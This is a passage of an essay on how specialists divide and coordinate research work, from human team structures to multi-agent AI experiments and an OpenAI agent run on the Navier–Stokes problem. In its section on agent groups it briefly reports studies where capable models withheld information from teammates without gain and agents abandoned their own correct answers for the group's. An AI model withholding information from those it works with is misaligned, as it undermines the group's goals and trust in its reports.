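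The timing also suggests that team size is not the main cause. Zheng and Hou show that average team size has risen fairly steadily since 1960. One life sciences study in the inventory found that disruption fell steeply between 1930 and 1950, stayed close to zero for decades after 1970, and has risen modestly since 2000. If larger teams were the main cause, disruption should have kept falling as teams grew. However, another study in the inventory reports that the decline sped up after 2000, so this argument isn't conclusive.

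### Why a large team might score low

If large teams are less disruptive, the choice between one large team and many small ones depends partly on why. Coordination costs are one possible reason, since someone with an unusual idea has to convince more people in a large team, and any of them may prefer something more familiar. Wu, Wang and Evans found that the same people were less disruptive when they worked in larger teams. Teams with broader knowledge also combined ideas from more distant journals, but this advantage stopped growing at eight to ten members and then reversed. They suggest that distant ideas are easier to combine when a few people know both subjects than when the knowledge is spread across many. If so, adding specialists may bring the right knowledge into a team without anyone combining it.

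Caution is another possible reason. A large team has salaries to pay and needs a steady supply of successes, so it may avoid questions that could lead nowhere. Small teams can face the same pressure. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from major government agencies, small teams' papers were no more disruptive than large teams' papers. Wu, Wang and Evans suggest that reviewers may choose safe proposals, that applicants may write safe proposals because they expect reviewers to prefer them, or that small teams may feel bound to the plan they promised. A funder who splits one large grant into ten small ones but keeps the same committee and application form may therefore still get cautious projects.

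Large teams may also score low because people form them to develop known ideas. The International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium published its paper on the human genome in 2001, with more than 200 authors and 452 references. Petersen and colleagues note that it has a disruption score of −0.017, whereas James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which has six references, scores 0.96. The consortium needed many people because it had a huge, well-defined task that followed from decades of earlier work, so its low score is no reason to think a smaller team should have done it.

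The three explanations lead to different decisions. If coordination is the problem, smaller teams should help. If caution is the problem, the funder needs to change how it selects and judges projects. If the task is to develop existing ideas, a low score is no reason to change anything.

### Which job the team is for

Absorbing existing results is a kind of development. Suppose a group spends a year working out why a machine-made proof is correct and publishes an explanation. Later authors who use the result may well cite both the proof and the explanation, which lowers the explanation's disruption score. The group would score badly because it had succeeded in connecting people with the original result. The finding that large teams are less disruptive, even if true, therefore need not count against using them to absorb existing results.

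Review articles are a partial exception. A review scores as disruptive when later authors cite it instead of the papers it covers, perhaps because it explains them so well that readers no longer need the originals. Wu, Wang and Evans found that reviews with more authors were considerably less disruptive. One or two people may write a clearer synthesis than a larger group does. But reviews with more authors may also have more references, which lowers their score whether or not they are clear.

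Small teams seem better suited to deciding which questions to ask next. James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 study, advises funders to support many small and largely disconnected projects, as a venture capitalist would, because most attempts at discovery fail. Disconnected projects are less likely to share assumptions, so one may notice what the others have missed. For the same reason, two separate teams can check a doubtful result better than one team twice the size.

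Separate teams also spend less time on coordination. Suppose a funder can pay 60 specialists and g, the returns exponent, is 0.7, which is within the range that evidence from software teams suggests. One team of 60 does as much as about 18 people working alone. Twelve separate teams of five do as much as about 37, about twice the output of the single team. In general, splitting a group into m equal teams multiplies its output by m^(1 − g), so the advantage disappears when g is 1.

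That calculation includes what each team produces but not whether the results fit together. This matters little if the twelve teams study unrelated results, but if a discovery in one team changes what the other eleven should believe, somebody has to notice and tell them. The twelve teams could give up just over half of their output to do this and still match the single large team. If keeping one another informed would take more than that, the funder should choose the large team, regardless of its disruption score.

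## Dividing the work so that specialists need fewer links

How much separate teams have to tell one another depends on how their tasks are divided. A planner should first look for boundaries that let each team ignore most of what the others do. If there are none, a few people can try to understand the whole problem themselves while others help them. Layers of integrators should be a last resort, because every layer loses information.

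### Hiding what others don't need to know

The classic advice on where to divide work comes from software. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways to divide a small program that makes an index. The program takes a line of text, repeatedly moves the first word to the end, and lists all the versions in alphabetical order. For "Cats eat fish", it also lists "eat fish cats" and "fish cats eat", so a reader can look up the line under any of its words.

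Most programmers would divide this program by its steps. One person writes the part that reads the text, another the part that shifts the words, and others the parts that sort and print. All of them work directly with the same tables in memory, so they must agree on the exact format before anyone can get far. Parnas instead gave each person a decision that might later change, such as how to store the lines, and hid it from everyone else. The others received only the interface, a list of requests they could make, such as one for the third character of the second word in line ten.

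Parnas then asked which parts of the program the programmers would have to rewrite if they changed their minds.

| Decision that changes | Parts affected if divided by steps | Parts affected if divided by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | One | One |
| Keeping all lines in memory | All | One |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All | One |
| Storing an index of the shifted lines instead of the lines themselves | Three | One |
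| Sorting everything in advance | At least two | One |

Each additional part that a change affects means another person has to hear about it. Parnas also thought that people could understand his version one part at a time, whereas the version divided by steps made sense only as a whole. He called this a subjective judgment, and he did not measure how much communication either version needed. The example is persuasive as an illustration, but it is a weak test because a good programmer could have written the entire program in a week or two.

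An interface that reveals too much makes later improvements harder. Parnas admitted making this mistake in his own interface, which specified the order of the shifted lines although nobody needed to know that order. This ruled out a version that produced the lines in alphabetical order from the start, which would have made the sorting part unnecessary.

People can also rely on an interface that they have misunderstood. *Talk to Me* (Milewicz and Raybourn, 2018) describes a case in Trilinos, a collection of several dozen mathematical software packages at Sandia National Laboratories. The packages share standardised interfaces and use a standard set of commands to pass data between processors. During the acceptance tests for a new supercomputer, an application built on Trilinos lost nearly 30% of its performance when it ran more than about 131,000 processes at once. A developer spent three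 weeks tracing the problem. The developers of one package had misunderstood what one of the standard commands did, and the computer's vendor had also supplied a slow version of that command.

Trilinos developers had made the same mistake several times before. They introduced it into three packages between 1998 and 2000 and fixed it in 2005. By then somebody had copied the faulty lines into a fourth package, where they stayed until 2015. The package that failed the supercomputer test got the bug in 2014, and a developer fixed it in 2017. Each time, the people who found the bug told colleagues and left notes in the code and the issue tracker, but the warning did not reach the next people who needed it.

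Milewicz and Raybourn also surveyed 36 people who work on Trilinos. Of these, 83% had problems understanding code that somebody else had written, and 58% had trouble keeping track of changes elsewhere that affected their own code. Developers in more closely connected teams reported fewer problems. A correlation within one project can't prove that the connections prevented the problems, but it is a reason to keep some links that the interfaces seem to make unnecessary.

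Interfaces work when the parts affect one another in a few ways that people can list in advance. The allergen card in the wedding kitchen is useful because cooks already know that nuts and shellfish can be dangerous. If a guest reacts to an ingredient that isn't on the card, the waiter has to go back and ask the cooks. Such unlisted effects are more common in research than in software, since finding out how the parts affect one another may be the purpose of the research.

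### How the organisation shapes the answer

An organisation can settle the boundaries between parts of the work by accident, before anyone has studied the problem. Conway (1968) argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* that any organisation that designs a system will produce one whose structure copies the organisation's own lines of communication. Two parts of a system can work together only if their designers have talked and agreed how. In one of Conway's examples, a research contractor assigned five people to write a compiler for the programming language COBOL and three to write one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

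Conway counts theories as systems too. Air crash investigators have to combine separate accounts of the flight path, the radio messages and the damage to the aircraft. Suppose the pilot misheard an instruction because a failing generator caused interference. If the people who study the radio messages never speak to the people who study the wreckage, the investigators will probably blame the pilot in one chapter of the final report and describe a faulty generator in another. Similarly, a funder who divides specialists into a physics team and a biology team is likely to get a separate explanation from each.

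The argument is nearly true by definition, and Conway admits in a note that it may be trivial, depending on what counts as a negotiation between two groups. His examples are anecdotes, but Wikipedia's article *Conway's law* lists later case studies that support him, including one that University of Maryland researchers conducted with Microsoft.

Conway advises organising people according to who needs to talk to whom, and remaining able to reorganise them, because the first design is almost never the best. After each reorganisation, though, people have to learn again whom to ask about what. A planner can reduce this relearning by letting a few people explore the problem before assigning everyone else to teams.

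### A small core with helpers

Some problems are hard to divide well because nearly every part affects the others. It may then be better to reduce the number of people who have to know everything. Conway wrote that when a design becomes almost too complicated for its designer to understand, the designer can struggle to simplify it or give parts of it to other people. Managers usually push for delegation, because a manager who misses a deadline without having spent the whole budget looks negligent. Two people working for a year cost about as much as a hundred working for a week, but Conway thought that two well-chosen people would design the better system.

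Brooks's surgical team gives such people more help without adding designers. One programmer, the surgeon, designs and writes the program. A copilot knows the design well enough to criticise it and to take over if necessary. The other eight do jobs such as testing, making tools, editing the documentation and keeping records. If everybody deals only with the surgeon, the ten members have 9 links instead of 45. Two hundred people could form 20 such teams, and only the surgeons would need to agree with one another. There would be 180 links within the teams and 190 between the surgeons, a total of 370 instead of 19,900.

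The arrangement saves links because most members don't try to understand the subject. It can help a few experts get through more work, but it doesn't increase the number of people who can judge the results. It also fails when the problem becomes too large for one surgeon to understand, which the burden of knowledge makes more likely as a field grows. If twenty surgeons each understand a twentieth of the subject, they still have to combine what they know.

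Scientific teams seem to divide their work much less sharply than this. In *Co-contributorship Network and Division of Labor in Individual Scientific Collaborations*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) analysed who did what in 138,787 papers from the PLoS journals. Most authors shared every task they did with at least one coauthor. Authors who did all their tasks alone were either supervising team leaders or people who made a minor, specialised contribution. Those who did some tasks alone and shared others tended to be senior authors responsible for funding and supervision.

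This could mean that scientific work is hard to divide, or that scientists have made little effort to divide it. The contribution statements also use broad categories. Two people listed under "analyzed the data" may have worked through every result together, or each may have analyzed a separate experiment without talking much.

### Layers of integrators

When a subject is too large for any core team, an organisation can appoint integrators to combine what the specialists know. A thousand specialists have 499,500 possible links between them. Suppose instead that every ten specialists report to one of 100 integrators, every ten of those integrators report to one of ten second-level integrators, and those ten report to one person at the top. The organisation then needs 111 integrators but has only 1,110 links.

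Integrators reduce the number of links specialists need, but their summaries lose information. If each summary keeps 70% of what matters, only 34% reaches the top after three summaries (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). For 70% to reach the top, each summary would have to keep 89%. Using fewer layers also reduces the loss, but then each integrator has to follow the work of more people. Conway noted that managers commonly limit themselves to about seven subordinates, which would add layers and increase the loss.

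| People reporting to each integrator | Integrators for 1,000 specialists | Summaries on the way to the top | Share that reaches the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 168 | 4 | 24% |
| 10 | 111 | 3 | 34% |
| 32 | 33 | 2 | 49% |

Connections between results are lost more often than individual results are. In the tree with groups of ten, about 90% of all pairs of specialists share no superior except the person at the top. Suppose two of these specialists each know a fact that matters only in combination with the other, like the chemist who knew that a drug breaks down in sunlight and the nurse who knew that patients keep it on the windowsill. If each fact has a 70% chance of surviving each summary, independently of the other, each has a 34% chance of reaching the top, and the chance that both do is about 12%. The person at the top must then notice that the two facts belong together.

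If the chemist and the nurse reported to the same integrator, there would be a 49% chance that both facts reached that person. A planner who uses a hierarchy should therefore group people by how much their results bear on one another, even if this puts a chemist and a nurse in the same group of ten. It also helps if specialists can contact people in other branches directly. If each had ten such contacts, the organisation would gain 5,000 links, only about 1% of the possible number.

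### Passing up only the hard problems

A hierarchy loses less information if it doesn't try to summarise everything. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, models an organisation in which production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialised problem solvers. This is useful when it is hard to find out who knows the answer to a problem. A worker doesn't need to search through a thousand colleagues, because they always take their questions to the same person, who either answers them or passes them up.

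Suppose each of the 1,000 specialists meets ten problems a week, solves nine and passes one up. Each of the 100 integrators above them then receives ten problems, solves nine and passes one up. Each of the ten integrators above those does the same, so only ten of the 10,000 problems a week reach the top.

This works less well when problems become unfamiliar. If people at every level can solve only 70% of the problems they receive, 3,000 go to the first layer of integrators, 900 to the second and 270 to the top. The specialists pass up three times as many problems as before, but the person at the top receives 27 times as many. Such a hierarchy therefore suits results that mostly resemble earlier ones. If many results use new methods, unsolved problems will soon build up near the top.

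In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard used the earnings and organisation of US lawyers to estimate that working in hierarchies raises their production by at least 30%. They fitted an economic model to get this figure because they could not observe the same lawyers working with and without a hierarchy. The gain depends on partners being able to answer an associate's question quickly, which is easier when both have studied law.

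More production doesn't necessarily mean more understanding. In *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006) use a related model to find that hierarchies increase differences in knowledge, and that low-skill workers learn relatively less than they would if everyone worked alone. This may suit a firm, which can spend less on training people who can pass hard questions upwards, but it is a disadvantage for a group that wants many members to understand a subject.

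Passing problems up also depends on people recognising them. The Trilinos programmers who misunderstood the command had no reason to ask anyone about it, because their code appeared to work. The nurse would have no reason to mention the windowsill. Integrators therefore also need to look for problems themselves, for example by regularly examining a random sample of work that nobody has questioned.

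### Particle physics and trust

Particle physics has some of the largest successful divisions of labour in science. The ATLAS and CMS collaborations at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, each have thousands of members. In 2012 they announced that they had found the Higgs boson, and their joint 2015 paper on its mass has more than 5,000 authors. Nobody could build the detectors, write the software and check the statistics alone, so each author has to trust a lot of work they cannot check.

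Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, defends the view that it can be rational to believe a result without having the evidence for it. Suppose Anna has measured how a detector responds to heat, and Ben needs the result for his analysis. Ben may lack the training to make the measurement himself, and he may be unable to judge or even understand Anna's evidence. Hardwig argues that Ben can still be justified in believing the result if he has good reasons to think Anna has carried out the necessary inquiry. If he insisted on working everything out himself, his beliefs would be cruder and less reliable.

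Ben can ask Carla whether Anna is competent, but then he has to trust Carla as well. Hardwig points out that asking other experts refines our dependence on experts but doesn't end it. This chain of trust must eventually reach someone who has the evidence. If all the members of a collaboration assume that somebody else has checked a result, the chain may never reach such a person.

Hardwig applied this to a physics team that had measured how often collisions produce charmed particles. No single author had all the evidence for the published number. Hardwig thought this could mean either that a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or that the community knows the result although no individual does. He found the second description easier to accept.

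Hardwig says that Ben's reasons for trusting Anna are not evidence that her result is true. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees that experts depend on one another but rejects Hardwig's claim because he thinks it leads to paradoxes. Either way, a collaboration must give Ben good reasons to trust Anna, and somebody must be able to tell when she is wrong.

Trust can justify belief without providing understanding. Ben can use Anna's measurement without being able to explain it or say what would follow if it were faulty. The collaboration as a whole may still understand its result, but only if some people understand how the detector, software and statistics connect.

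Unlike many other groups, particle physicists share years of training in the same subject, so Ben at least knows what kind of question to ask Anna. They also have a common goal and a machine that no smaller group could afford. ATLAS and CMS use different detectors to look for the same particles, so each can check the other's results without relying on trust inside either collaboration. A group that follows machine-made results in physics, medicine and economics would have to create these conditions deliberately.

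### From Polymath to the Equational Theories Project

Mathematicians have tried to open their collaborations to strangers. In 2009 Timothy Gowers invited anyone interested to work on a problem in public on his blog. Within weeks, participants in this first Polymath project had found a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result in combinatorics. A later Polymath project built on Yitang Zhang's 2013 proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million, and reduced that bound to 246.

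Polymath proofs end up as papers, so an individual mathematician can read and understand the whole argument. But somebody has to turn hundreds of comments into such a paper. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Equational Theories Project* that Polymath needed human moderators to review and integrate the contributions, and that this would not have worked for their project, which had to settle more than 22 million mathematical statements. At one minute per statement, a single moderator would have needed over 180 years of full-time work.

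Tao started the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to try a different way to collaborate. It studied laws about operations that, like addition, combine two things into a third. The commutative law, for example, is x ◊ y = y ◊ x, where ◊ stands for the operation. The participants took the 4,694 simplest laws of this kind and asked, for each ordered pair, whether every operation that obeys the first law must also obey the second.

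A single example can show that one algebraic law doesn't imply another. Averaging two numbers obeys the commutative law, because their order doesn't matter, but not the associative law, which says that (x ◊ y) ◊ z = x ◊ (y ◊ z). Averaging 0 and 4 and then averaging the result with 8 gives 5, while averaging 0 with the average of 4 and 8 gives 3. The commutative law therefore doesn't imply the associative law. Anyone can check this without knowing what the other participants are doing, which makes the work highly separable.

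More than fifty people took part, some of them without graduate training in mathematics. They completed the main task on 14 April 2025. Computers tried every operation on sets of up to four elements, and 524 of these operations were enough to refute 96% of the false implications. Participants had to prove or refute fewer than 600,000 of the 22 million statements directly, because the rest followed from these by simple logic. But the hardest case took several months, and its final proof needed more than 4,000 lines of code from several contributors.

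Formal verification let strangers contribute without first earning anyone's trust. They wrote their proofs in a language called Lean, and a computer checked each submission automatically. Contributors claimed tasks from a public list, and software prevented two people from claiming the same task at once. Fifty people have 1,225 possible links between them, but most contributors could work on a small set of laws without understanding anyone else's.

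Some of the work still needed people who knew how the parts fitted together. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but it can't check whether the statement is the one its author intended, so the maintainers had to review the definitions and theorems. They also reviewed the code, created tasks and helped people who were stuck. Bolan and colleagues compare them to the senior scientists on a large experiment and say the maintainers needed a reasonable grasp of both the big picture and the mathematical details.

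The project started with too few maintainers, which made it harder to review design choices in time. Participants developed a theory of "free magmas", a basic structure in this part of algebra, before they realised that Lean's main library already contained the concept. By then, changing the existing code was not worth the effort. As in Trilinos, existing knowledge did not reach the people who needed it.

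Nobody had to understand all the proofs, and probably nobody did. The maintainers understood how the main methods fitted together, and the only comprehensive record of the techniques is a written guide that the participants call the blueprint. Bolan and colleagues suspect that automated provers may have settled some questions too early, before anyone could find a more interesting proof that people could read. They also trained a small neural network that predicts with 99.7% accuracy whether one law implies another, but they cannot fully explain why it is so accurate.

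The organisers chose the problem because it had a clear end point, required little background knowledge and broke naturally into millions of small questions. A project to understand one long proof, in which each step depends on ideas from the previous ones, would have none of these advantages. The members could still use formal verification to check which steps are correct, but they would have to talk to one another to find out why the steps work.

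### Using AI in place of human links

An AI system might make some conversations between specialists unnecessary. It can explain an unfamiliar term, answer a question about another field or summarise a colleague's work. In the best-known test, reported in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

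People who worked alone with AI produced ideas of about the same quality as pairs without it. The AI also seemed to supply some of the knowledge a partner would have brought. Individuals from research and development who worked without AI tended to suggest technical solutions, and their commercial colleagues tended to suggest commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they used AI.

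Random assignment makes this good evidence that AI can sometimes replace a partner on a short task. But the participants had to propose ideas, and the researchers did not test whether a chemist could defend the AI's commercial advice or spot an error in it. A pair has only one link, so the experiment provides little evidence about a group of a hundred. The AI's training data also probably included many examples of product development at consumer goods companies, but the AI would have much less information about an unpublished result that only one colleague understands.

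Even a partial replacement could make a large difference to a mixed group. In the earlier example, a group of 24 from three fields did the work of only 10.8 people. If AI translation halved the time each link between fields takes, from 3% of each person's week to 1.5%, the same group would do the work of 16.6 people. The returns exponent between 12 and 24 members would rise from 0.30 to 0.70. These figures assume that the translations are reliable. If people have to confirm each one with the colleague concerned, they may save no time.

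AI could also reduce the layers of summary in a hierarchy. If a system read the reports of all thousand specialists and kept 70% of what mattered in a single summary, twice as much would reach the top as in the three-layer tree. It might be even better for the system to write each specialist a separate digest of only the results that bear on their work. The specialists would then read a thousand digests in total, one each, instead of maintaining up to 499,500 links.

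But the system would have to recognise which results bear on one another, which is the hardest part of integration. If it fails to connect the chemist's fact with the nurse's, neither will know that anything is missing. If one model writes every digest, a single blind spot may affect them all. Müller's worry that language models can hide disagreements within a consortium also applies here.

Evidence from 2026 mostly concerns narrower tasks. *Lean Pool* (2026) describes an AI-maintained archive of more than a hundred formal mathematics projects, on subjects from logic to quantum algorithms. The projects were originally written for many different releases of Lean, and a proof that works in one release can fail in a later one, so the archive needs constant upkeep. In the Equational Theories Project, the maintainers did that upkeep. Lean can detect a failed repair, but no comparable program can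 check whether a summary has left out a fact that a biologist needed from a physicist.

Bianchini and Coroama found a drop in shared tasks, which is consistent with AI replacing some links between people. But we can't tell from this whether coauthors learned from AI what they would once have learned from each other.

A group that wants to rely on AI for its links can estimate how many connections the system misses. For a few weeks, some specialists continue to meet as before and write down every result from a colleague that changes their own work. They check how many of these the AI had already pointed out. If it found 14 out of 20, its digests catch roughly 70% of the connections people notice, and the group can decide whether the other 30% are worth the meetings. The figure leaves out connections that neither people nor the AI noticed, so the true share could be lower.

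The group should also ask the specialists to explain the connections that the AI found. If the AI reports that sunlight on a windowsill will ruin the drug, the chemist and the nurse can probably work out why in a few minutes, whereas without the AI they might have gone months without raising the subject. But if neither specialist can explain a link it reports between two long proofs, the group has another result to understand.

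## How far machine output scales by copying

The number of machine-made results people will have to understand depends partly on how cheaply AI developers can produce more. A developer can run more copies of a trained model, which avoids most of the difficulties of adding a person. But copies working together on one problem also have to coordinate, and in experiments this has often cancelled the benefit of adding them.

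### What a copy costs and what it lacks

Training a model is expensive, but the developer pays for it once. Running another copy takes more chips and electricity but no further training. Jones's burden of knowledge, by contrast, falls on every new specialist, because each has to study the field separately. If the field's body of knowledge grows, the developer has to train only one new model and can then run as many copies as the hardware allows.

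If one copy settles five separate problems a day, a hundred copies settle 500, as long as there are enough problems of the same difficulty. The returns exponent g is then 1. In joint work, a new copy starts with everything the model learned in training, but it has to read the other copies' messages or a summary to find out what they have found since. This takes minutes instead of the month Brooks allowed for training a newcomer, but the copies have to repeat it whenever something changes.

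Copies also share blind spots. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem each time it tries, and each try is independent. Ten copies would then solve it 97% of the time. But suppose the model also lacks an idea that 20% of problems require. With p for the chance per try and s for the share of problems that no copy can solve, n copies solve

(1 − s)[1 − (1 − p)^n]

of the problems. Ten copies solve 78%, and a hundred solve 80%. In the same way, a second bread machine with the same faulty thermostat burns the same loaves. Copies are also poor checks on one another, because a mistake that one overlooks may get past them all. Formal verification avoids this problem for proofs, since the checking program works differently from the model.

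### Where groups of agents helped and hurt

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps and can use tools such as web search. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 combinations of model, task and design. They used nine models: GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. They tested five designs:

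- Single: one agent does everything.
- Independent: three agents work separately, and a program puts their answers together without comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator divides the task among three agents and checks what they return.
- Decentralised: three agents debate with one another.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also exchange some messages directly.

The table shows how the best and worst group designs changed the success rate relative to a single agent, averaged over the models.

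| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best group design | Worst group design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web browsing | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
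| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

On average, groups did almost exactly as well as single agents. They did best on financial analysis because it divides naturally. One agent could read about regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. Planning in the game Minecraft doesn't divide this way. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary.

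Kim and colleagues gave every design about the same total computing budget, so a group of three agents had to split what a single agent could use alone. This is a fair way to compare designs but a harsh test of copying, because a developer who buys hardware for another copy increases the total computing available.

Groups seldom helped when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks. One exception in the table is that debate slightly improved results on the office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 63% of the time. In the peer-reviewed version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. It correctly predicted whether groups would help in 94% of the combinations used to validate it, but they tested only 16 combinations, with 20 tasks each.

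The threshold depends on the task as well as the model. A stronger model may no longer need partners for a task it used to fail, but it may still benefit from them on problems it would almost never solve alone.

Kim and colleagues also tried three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on the web-browsing tasks. The best group still beat a single agent, by 7%, 39% and 41% respectively. Independent agents now did slightly better than a single agent with both Gemini models, but still did 22% worse with GPT-5.2. The researchers' formula had predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three models, but it was not the best for any of them. A design's advantage with one model may therefore not carry over to the next.

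### How errors spread

According to Kim and colleagues, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised groups 7.8 times, hybrid groups 5.1 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of the extra computation that resulted from coordination failures, not counts of wrong answers. Independent groups failed on 63% of tasks on average, only 1.2 times the 53% rate for single agents. Centralised groups failed about as often as single agents. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, error amplification by itself did not significantly predict success.

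The difference between the designs still makes sense, because when agents work independently, nothing compares their answers and each mistake goes straight into the final result. An orchestrator can catch some of these mistakes. In centralised groups, about 8% of errors came from losing track of earlier information, compared with 16–25% for single agents. But hybrid groups, which use more elaborate coordination, misread messages, interfered with each other or lost track of the shared state in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralised groups.

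### More agents, more messages

Coordination also took time. A single agent needed an average of 7.2 turns to finish a task, whereas decentralised groups needed 26.1, centralised groups 27.7 and hybrid groups 44.3. Kim and colleagues summarise the growth for n agents as

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents. But the main experiments had at most four agents, and the design with the most turns also had the most ways to communicate, so part of the predicted increase may be due to the design rather than the number of agents. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Centralised groups of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five agents.

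Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, let the computing budget grow with the number of model copies. They used one to eight copies of Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5, two model families from 2024, each in a small and a large version. The copies took turns replying over three rounds, and each read the whole conversation so far before its turn. One copy then wrote the final answer.

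The amount of reading in this arrangement grows with the square of the number of agents. In three rounds, n agents write 3n messages, and an agent reads all the earlier messages before writing each new one. Leaving aside the final answer, the agents read a total of 3n(3n − 1)/2 messages, which is the formula for links between people with 3n messages in place of n people. Four agents read 66 messages, and eight read 276, about four times as many.

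Groups of the small models never gave a reliable improvement. With the large models, accuracy usually rose and then fell as Li and colleagues added agents. Longer conversations can make a model less accurate even without any coordination, so the researchers repeated the test with neutral filler text that made every conversation equally long, and accuracy still rose and then fell. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5 scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. But there were only 17 questions, each asked three times, so the fall from four agents to eight was four answers out of 51. The general pattern is more credible than any exact best group size.

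In these conversations, every agent reads everything. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which Qian and colleagues passed information only between neighbouring agents. Performance grew along an S-shaped curve in systems of hundreds or thousands of agents. As with people, the number of contacts each agent has may matter more than the number of agents.

Some of the losses resemble social loafing. Li and colleagues describe a study by Shehata and Li in which agents worked out the correct answer themselves but adopted the group's answer instead. They also cite *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that larger groups can struggle more to reach consensus.

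Better models don't necessarily coordinate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in groups instructed to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that had lacked the skill for the task, and small rewards for sharing helped those that had failed to cooperate. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models did worse together than one did alone.

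### A surgical team of agents

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, applied Brooks's surgical team to agents that build web applications. They first ran 1 to 32 agents on the model Kimi K2 Turbo without this structure. The average number of tokens (words or pieces of words) per agent was lowest with about eight agents.

Eight agents is not necessarily the best group size. Total token use kept rising with the number of agents, so a single agent used the fewest tokens to attempt an application. The scaling test did not measure whether larger groups built better applications, and tokens per agent can fall simply because each agent does less.

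In the surgical version, specialised agents communicate mainly through a coordinator. With 32 agents, this needs about 31 links instead of 496. Wu, Liang and Hu tested it on five applications with a different model, moonshot-v1-8k. The surgical version completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, which also gives agents specialised roles. But it used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long, so the extra computing may explain part of the improvement.

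In a separate comparison, the surgical team completed 86% of the functions, and Claude Code, a coding agent used as the single-agent baseline, completed 82% with about the same number of tokens. The surgical team took 34% longer on average, mostly because of one application, and only 6% longer on the other four. Wu, Liang and Hu did not test how performance changes as the surgical team grows, so their results show that a coordinator can produce good work with few links, but not that a group with this structure can grow without losses.

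Kim and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Wu, Liang and Hu all used models older than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and their own experiments had at most 32 agents. The largest reported success involved hundreds of times as many agents.

### The run behind the Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's proof shows that it can, because a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth external force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

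OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Problems and a few others. Agents could communicate within their own group. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth, and others looked for a counterexample. These attempts were largely separable, because a group looking for a proof doesn't need to know how the search for a counterexample is going.

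Nearly 100 agents then solved an easier problem in about 50 hours, showing that a flow can break down in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so it moved agents there from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later, OpenAI staff used Codex, its coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean.

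The agents sent 2.7 million messages during this work, or about 270 each. Ten thousand agents form almost 50 million possible pairs, so if each message went to one other agent, at most about 5% of the pairs exchanged a message. The agents also produced about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so most of what they wrote was probably their own work rather than conversation. OpenAI doesn't say how many agents read each message, so communication could have used much more resources than these figures suggest.

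Searching for a proof also suits copying because only one attempt has to succeed. If 10,000 independent agents each had a one in 10,000 chance of finding a proof, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would succeed. OpenAI's agents were not independent, and sharing ideas between groups may have improved their chances considerably. But OpenAI could discard thousands of failed attempts without having to fit them together, and Lean could check the successful one. A single agent would presumably have had almost no chance, so the 45% threshold gives no reason to expect a group to fail here.

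Copying also let OpenAI improve the agents during the search by switching them to a better version of the underlying model when one became available. To improve 10,000 mathematicians in the same way, someone would have to teach each of them.

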